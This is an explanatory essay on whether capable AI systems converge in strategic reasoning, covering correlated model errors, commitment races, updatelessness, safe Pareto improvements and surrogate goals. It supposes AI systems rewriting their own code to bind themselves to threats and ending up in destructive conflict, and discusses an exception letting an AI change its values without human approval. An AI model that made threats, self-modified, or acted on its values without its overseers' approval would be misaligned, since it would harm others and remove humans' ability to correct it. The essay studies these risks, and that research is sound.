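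*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that trained language models' representations scored 0.61 for similarity to each other on one common measure, while those of untrained networks scored 0.86. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' design. The trained models' representations were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because models could also become alike by learning the same statistical patterns in their data.

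Even if the hypothesis is right, it mostly supports the claim that capable agents would know similar things. Two drivers who understand a game of Chicken in the same way still have to decide who will swerve.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 give the same account of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this could be because any intelligent system would reach it, or because both companies trained their models on the same textbooks. Suppose agreement has a 95 per cent chance under the first explanation and 90 per cent under the second. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of the first only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

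Two models that both answer a question correctly will agree however different they are, so shared mistakes are more revealing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

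Different models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar designs as possible causes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four companies made similar errors about the world's writing systems, and attributes this to the web text they all learn from.

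Some shared errors may have other causes. A wrong answer can be tempting to any reader, and a mistake in the answer key makes models that answered correctly appear to share an error. Still, if models regularly share mistakes, researchers can't treat the models' agreement about strategy as independent confirmation.

Agreement can also be a poor guide to the correct answer. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked models and people to estimate how 121 games would turn out. Models that answered without reasoning resembled each other more than they resembled people, and their estimates tended to be further from the game-theoretic optimum.

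In the invented card games, Shadarevian and colleagues found that models of similar ability gave the same answer to identical prompts more often than models from the same company did. This suggests that capability contributes to agreement. Each company's models probably have more of their training in common with each other than with a rival's, so if shared training alone explained agreement, models from the same company should have agreed more often. But the best models nearly always found a move that was optimal against equilibrium play, so their agreement could reflect their accuracy. It is weak evidence about whether models would agree in games where several choices are reasonable.

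### An experiment that could separate the two causes

To find out whether capability or shared text produces agreement, researchers would need to vary them independently. They could divide a large body of text into two parts with no documents in common, remove game theory from both, and train small and large models on each. They would then give all the models new games and compare their choices. The two explanations predict different results:

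| Pair of models | If shared text causes agreement | If capability causes agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two large models, same text | Agree | Agree |
| Two large models, different text | Disagree | Agree |
| Two small models, same text | Agree | Disagree |

Comparisons of commercial models mostly fall in the first row, where both explanations predict the same thing. The second row matters most. A test would need both games with a single best strategy and games with several equilibria, such as Chicken, because large models might agree on how to play the first kind but not the second.

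The experiment would be expensive, and keeping the two bodies of text separate would be hard. Deleting game theory textbooks wouldn't be enough, because economics, evolutionary biology and poker guides contain many of the same ideas. Ordinary stories and news reports also show how people bargain, so two sets of English documents would reflect many of the same bargaining habits even if they had no sentence in common. Researchers could reduce this problem by using text from different languages and periods, but all of it would still come from humans.

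A cheaper version would add different texts to otherwise identical training. Some models could be trained on documents that treat Nash's bargaining solution as the fair one, and others on documents that favour Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Researchers could also add a false claim, such as that always choosing heads is the safest strategy in matching pennies. More capable models should be better at rejecting the false claim, because they can check it by working through the payoffs. If they still followed whichever bargaining rule their documents favoured, this would suggest that intelligence corrects mistakes about theorems but doesn't determine which bargaining rule a model uses.

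## Whether strategic problems can be left for smarter systems to solve

An agent that is sure to discover the best way to bargain may have to bargain before then. If it binds itself to a demand in the meantime, anything it learns later may come too late. So people can agree that superintelligent agents would eventually know more about strategy than any human, and still disagree about whether humans need to work on these problems now.

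### How a commitment race works

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considered agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten someone if it expects the threat to work. Unless it has a reputation to protect, it will also give in to a credible threat, because by then giving in has better consequences than resisting.

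In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer yield. The other driver would get 0 by daring and gets 1 by yielding, so he yields and she gets 4. Each driver would like to be the one who does this first. In general, the race goes like this:

1. An agent that learns of someone else's binding commitment does best by adapting to it.
2. Each agent therefore wants others to learn of its commitment before they make their own, and wants to commit before it learns of theirs.
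3. Thinking about game theory tends to involve working out what others will do, so each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought for long.
4. If several agents do this, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands, and none of them can back down.

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order of events. If an AI built in 2035 predicts what an AI built in 2040 will commit to, and adapts to it, the later AI has won the race to commit first.

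Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 units. If both think carefully before committing, they get 50 each. If only one hurries, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both hurry, there is a probability *c* that neither sees the other's commitment in time and both get nothing. Otherwise, each is equally likely to commit first and get 80, leaving 20 for the other. So when both hurry, each expects 50(1 − *c*). When *c* is below 0.6, this is more than the 20 that an AI gets by waiting while the other hurries, so hurrying is better whatever the other does. With *c* at 0.4, both hurry and expect 30 each, although each would have got 50 if both had waited.

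One objection is that intelligent agents would avoid a bad outcome that even a human can see coming. Kokotajlo replies that agents want to think longer but also want to commit early, and that the second motive will make them commit sooner than would otherwise be best. When they commit, they may be less wise than humans in some relevant way, however wise they become later. An agent that is already efficient relative to humans wouldn't make a commitment that a human could predict was a mistake. But it might have made the commitment before it became efficient, or as a reasonable gamble given what it believed at the time.

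In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI can bind itself just by changing its code, which would make its threats more credible than a human's, and that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Another objection is that an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other arguments for haste, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. He hopes this is right but doesn't count on it. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain that commitment races are a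 big problem.

Early AI systems might be able to start conflicts before they can prevent them, as Clifton warns, because they may not yet reflect on their own thinking well enough to see a conflict coming. He suggests that researchers write a manual for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in an AI. The aim would be to start the AI's own deliberation well enough that it could work out the rest, so the researchers wouldn't need to solve bargaining themselves.

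### The case for leaving the work to later systems

The simplest argument for waiting is that a superintelligence won't need humans to teach it the best bargaining mathematics. It will have a strong incentive to bargain well and will be far better than people at working out how. If some procedure would let all agents avoid damaging conflict, each agent also has a reason to look for it. Few people work on AI safety, and supporters of waiting would rather these researchers worked on problems that AI systems have no incentive to solve.

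This argument assumes that the superintelligence will have time to think before it has to commit. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* defends that assumption. It considers superintelligent agents that are too far apart to communicate and that influence each other only by simulating what the other will do. Each agent has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and before its own reasoning takes too much computing power for the other to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so the agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't look at the other's commitment.

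If neither side looks, their demands may still overlap. The post's solution is a rule that limits the damage. Suppose both sides demand 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends up with *x*, then

*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), so *x* = 47.

The further penalty discourages greed. Without it, a side that demanded 70 would still end up with 49, the most it could have got from this opponent, so it would lose nothing by demanding 70 in case the other side asked for only 30. With the penalty, the opponent gets 30, which is 21 short of 51, and destroys another 10.5 points, leaving the greedy side with 38.5.

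Under this rule, the two sides lose little if their demands overlap slightly, but they lose more as the overlap grows. If both sides demanded 55 and applied the same rule, each would get 35, and if both demanded 60, each would get 20. The post relies on superintelligent agents guessing each other's demands well, which is harder if they have different ideas of fairness.

Within days the author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to anyone who locked in an extreme demand before they could have known about the exception. This gets the agent something from opponents who can no longer change their minds. It also doesn't seem to encourage extreme demands, because anyone who makes one in response to the exception doesn't qualify for it. But if agents generally add this exception, those who blindly commit to extreme demands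 will get what they want, and the race to commit first will begin again.

A commenter replied that an agent can refuse an extreme demand to punish the earlier decision to make it. If most agents with fixed, unfair demands had adopted them as a ploy, others would learn to suspect all such agents and refuse their demands. The author thought this might be a better account than the original, but became less sure that commitment races end fairly.

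The author had also begun to doubt whether an agent can think about bargaining without accidentally imagining its opponent accurately enough to be influenced. Greater intelligence might make this harder to prevent, because a very capable agent may see what its opponent will do as soon as it considers the problem, while a simple agent can easily avoid working it out.

### What updatelessness solves

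An agent that could learn about a threat without having to give in would not need to avoid learning about it. Decision theorists call an agent *updateless* if it acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned certain facts. In the counterfactual mugging described earlier, an updateless agent pays the $100 even after the coin lands tails, because agreeing to pay was the best policy before the toss.

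In Chicken, an updateless driver might follow the policy of driving straight even after seeing the other driver throw out their steering wheel. An opponent who foresees this has no reason to throw it out, so the updateless driver no longer gains anything by avoiding information about the opponent's commitment.

However, the policy can do badly if the driver's beliefs about opponents are wrong. Suppose every opponent throws out the wheel unless it foresees that this won't work. If it does foresee this, both drivers yield and get 3. If a fraction *a* of opponents can foresee the policy, the policy averages 3*a*, because the driver crashes into all the others and gets 0. Always yielding gets 1, so the policy is better only if *a* is more than a third. A driver who starts out thinking that *a* is 40 per cent will adopt the policy, and will keep to it even after seeing an opponent throw out the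 wheel, who has evidently not foreseen it. If the true figure is 20 per cent, the driver averages 0.6, which is less than yielding would get.

Updatelessness also doesn't end the commitment race. *The Commitment Races problem* points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent still has to decide how long to think first. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned about the idea, and says he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

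An agent that commits early may not yet have thought of the best policy. For example, someone worried about conflict might bind herself to accept any offer above 20 per cent, and only later hear of Yudkowsky's policy for unfair offers. She would have preferred that policy, but she is already bound to one that opponents can exploit.

A possible remedy is for the agent to commit to doing whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. It could then adopt better policies as it discovers them without giving in to threats. But the early agent has to define "wiser". If its definition assumes that good reasoning always starts from a prior, and the agent later decides this is wrong, it will still be bound by a theory of knowledge it no longer believes.

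### Why some of the work may not be able to wait

DiGiovanni thinks people can safely leave some of these problems to AI systems, but fewer than optimists suppose. An AI might be excellent at engineering, or at problems where everyone wants the same outcome, without being good at commitment races. Such races are unusual, and most training would give it little practice at them. Early systems may face a race before they have thought about the subject as much as human specialists have.

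Humans could also make the mistakes themselves. Developers who had heard of Yudkowsky's policy might train a system to follow it without any safeguard for meeting agents that follow a different policy. Someone needs to know enough to advise them against this before deployment. Companies that understood the risk could at least tell their systems to be cautious about commitments and to consult people before making them, but this would help only if those people understood the issues.

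The argument for waiting also tends to assume an ideal reasoner, whereas real systems will probably be descendants of today's language models. Their training may give them bargaining habits they never examine. A model trained mostly in settings that reward cooperation may look for mutual gains, while one trained in harsher settings may look for weaknesses to exploit. The Kimi experiment described earlier showed that training on only 32 stories could change which decision theory a model favoured. Clifton points out that an AI that learns its preferences from people might also copy biases that make people more prone to conflict than they would want to be on reflection.

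If AI systems learn bargaining from humans or defer to them, they may be only about as good at it as humans are. That isn't necessarily disastrous. Many people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. AI systems with human-level skill might likewise quarrel for a while and then set up rules they could enforce. But threats between AI systems may be unlike anything in human history, so human habits could work less well for AI systems than for people.

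Training could also help. *why are we so complacent about ai hell*, a forum post about the risk of extreme suffering, suggests that people could use their head start to put solutions and focal points into public training data, for AI systems to coordinate on later. According to the post, any reasonably rational AI would adopt such solutions voluntarily. A rational AI could plausibly find theorems without this help, but it is much less likely to find focal points. A sufficiently intelligent agent can derive both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, but it cannot derive which one other agents will expect. If several large companies trained their systems to use the same rule, that rule would become the obvious choice, even if it were no better than the other. This would have to happen before developers settled the training data for the systems that matter.

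### Whether a simple theory of bargaining exists

People who plan to wait for the right decision theory also assume that one exists. There may be no simple rule, like causal, evidential or updateless decision theory, that does well when many different agents are learning about each other and changing themselves. Most people might outperform the best such rule in that environment, because they rely on a mix of habits, moral feelings and judgement that no short formula captures.

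In that case, a better starting point might be a wise person with good tools and plenty of time, or an agent that maximises expected value but won't do anything it recognises as letting itself be exploited. It could study how human societies have handled oaths, feuds and competing ideas of fairness, and postpone detailed thought about what hostile agents might do until it understood the general problem better. AI systems can therefore put off some of this work too.

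This possibility is compatible with optimism. Bullying works only if most victims give in, and few real agents are as purely calculating as commitment races require. People have inherited pride and a desire for revenge, and AI systems may acquire something similar. If most agents resist bullies, aggressive commitments mainly lead to damaging fights.

But resistance deters only agents that respond to it, which was DiGiovanni's objection to the Fair Policy. An aggressive agent may refuse to reconsider its commitment because it fears losing bargaining power, just as the other side refuses to give in.

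### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on what is fair might still agree to make their disagreements less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

The earlier example of North and South shows how this could work. The two countries dispute territory worth 100, and after fighting costs of 10 each, North expects 60 from war and South expects 20. Suppose they agree beforehand to bargain as they otherwise would, but to simulate the war instead of fighting it if talks fail, and to honour the result. If talks fail, North then expects 70 and South expects 30. Each expects 10 more than from war, and they never have to agree on a fair division. However, both have to trust the simulation, and the loser has to be unable to back out.

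The agreement works only if neither side raises its demands. Suppose North can ask for 65, which South will certainly accept, or for 75, which North thinks South will accept with 25 per cent probability. If refusal means war, asking for 75 gives North 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 60 = 63.75 on average, so North asks for 65 and South gets 35. Under the agreement, refusal leads only to a simulation, so asking for 75 gives North 75 if South accepts and an expected 70 if it refuses. North therefore asks for 75, and South gets 25 by accepting or an expected 30 by refusing, both less than the 35 it would have got without the agreement.

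South should therefore take part only if North's demand doesn't depend on South's participation. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition *participation independence*. A stricter condition is that North must ask for no more than it would have asked for had it known in advance that South wouldn't take part. For example, North could ask everyone for 75 because it expects most of them to accept simulated wars, which would meet the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled which condition agents would insist on.

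Another type of safe Pareto improvement is a *surrogate goal*. An AI's designers give it a new goal that doesn't matter to anyone, such as preventing simulations of clouds, and have it respond to threats against this goal as it would to threats against what they really value. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to a 2017 article by Tobias Baumann. In the Center's version, the AI cares very slightly more about the new goal, so that extortionists have a reason to threaten that instead. They can extract about as much as before, but if the AI refuses and they carry out the threat, they simulate clouds instead of harming something the designers value.

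DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate if their demands clash. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program and to have it accept any renegotiated outcome that gives the player at least as much as its worst Pareto-efficient outcome. In Chicken, that minimum is the 1 point a driver gets by yielding to one who dares, so renegotiation could turn a crash worth 0 into an outcome worth at least 1 to each. They also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum.

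The proofs assume that players choose their programs independently and can check exactly what the other program would have done in other circumstances. Such checks would be very hard for today's language models. The proofs also assume that players don't expect opponents who refuse to renegotiate to
bargain harder against players who are willing to renegotiate. Without such conditions, agents might reject the arrangement or insist on different versions of it, which would bring back the original problem.

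### The Center on Long-Term Risk's current plans

In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but it worries that people or early AI systems might accidentally make this impossible. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

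The agenda has three parts:

- testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or misunderstand safe Pareto improvements when someone explains them;
- working out when agents would choose to use these methods, and persuading AI companies to keep the option open where it is cheap to do so;
- preparing to hand over more of the research to AI assistants.

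The last part is a plan for leaving work to smarter systems. The centre's researchers had the informal impression, which they did not measure, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. They expected that models might soon be able to do much more. They also acknowledged that they may learn little about later models from testing current ones, and that training a model to avoid hasty commitments might make it delay useful ones.

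The plans have changed in response to criticism. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside experts at a February workshop stressed the need to clarify the basic concepts and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) has since described how he would run such tests and what he would count as a clear failure.

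### Questions to settle before irreversible decisions

A broader proposal is to ensure that AI systems become wiser before they do anything irreversible in unfamiliar territory. But some of the relevant questions are about what counts as a mistake, so a system can't learn the answers from its mistakes. In one imagined conversation, two copies of a very capable and well-intentioned AI consider cooperating with distant superintelligences. One copy estimates a probability of 0.213 that a certain group of these superintelligences makes decisions the way it does. It says it trusts the method behind this estimate because the method has worked well in the past. The other copy replies that they need a standard for "working" before they can say that the method has worked.

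The topics on which a system would need sound initial views include:

- what makes a philosophical argument trustworthy;
- which prior probabilities are reasonable, and whether beliefs should take the form of exact probabilities at all;
- how to allow for possibilities that nobody has thought of yet;
- how an agent with limited computing power should reason about what other agents would do;
- which decision theory to use, and what to do when unsure.

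Several of these affect bargaining directly. An agent's choice of policy depends on its prior beliefs about other agents, and the agent may have strategic reasons to ignore evidence that would change those beliefs. Two systems with the same values and mathematical ability could therefore think for a very long time and still adopt incompatible policies.

The people who build the first such systems could leave them nearly all the detailed work, but will inevitably influence where that work starts. If the first systems begin with poor standards for judging arguments, they may use those standards to design their successors. Nobody has yet worked out which of these topics most need human attention beforehand, or how much would be enough.
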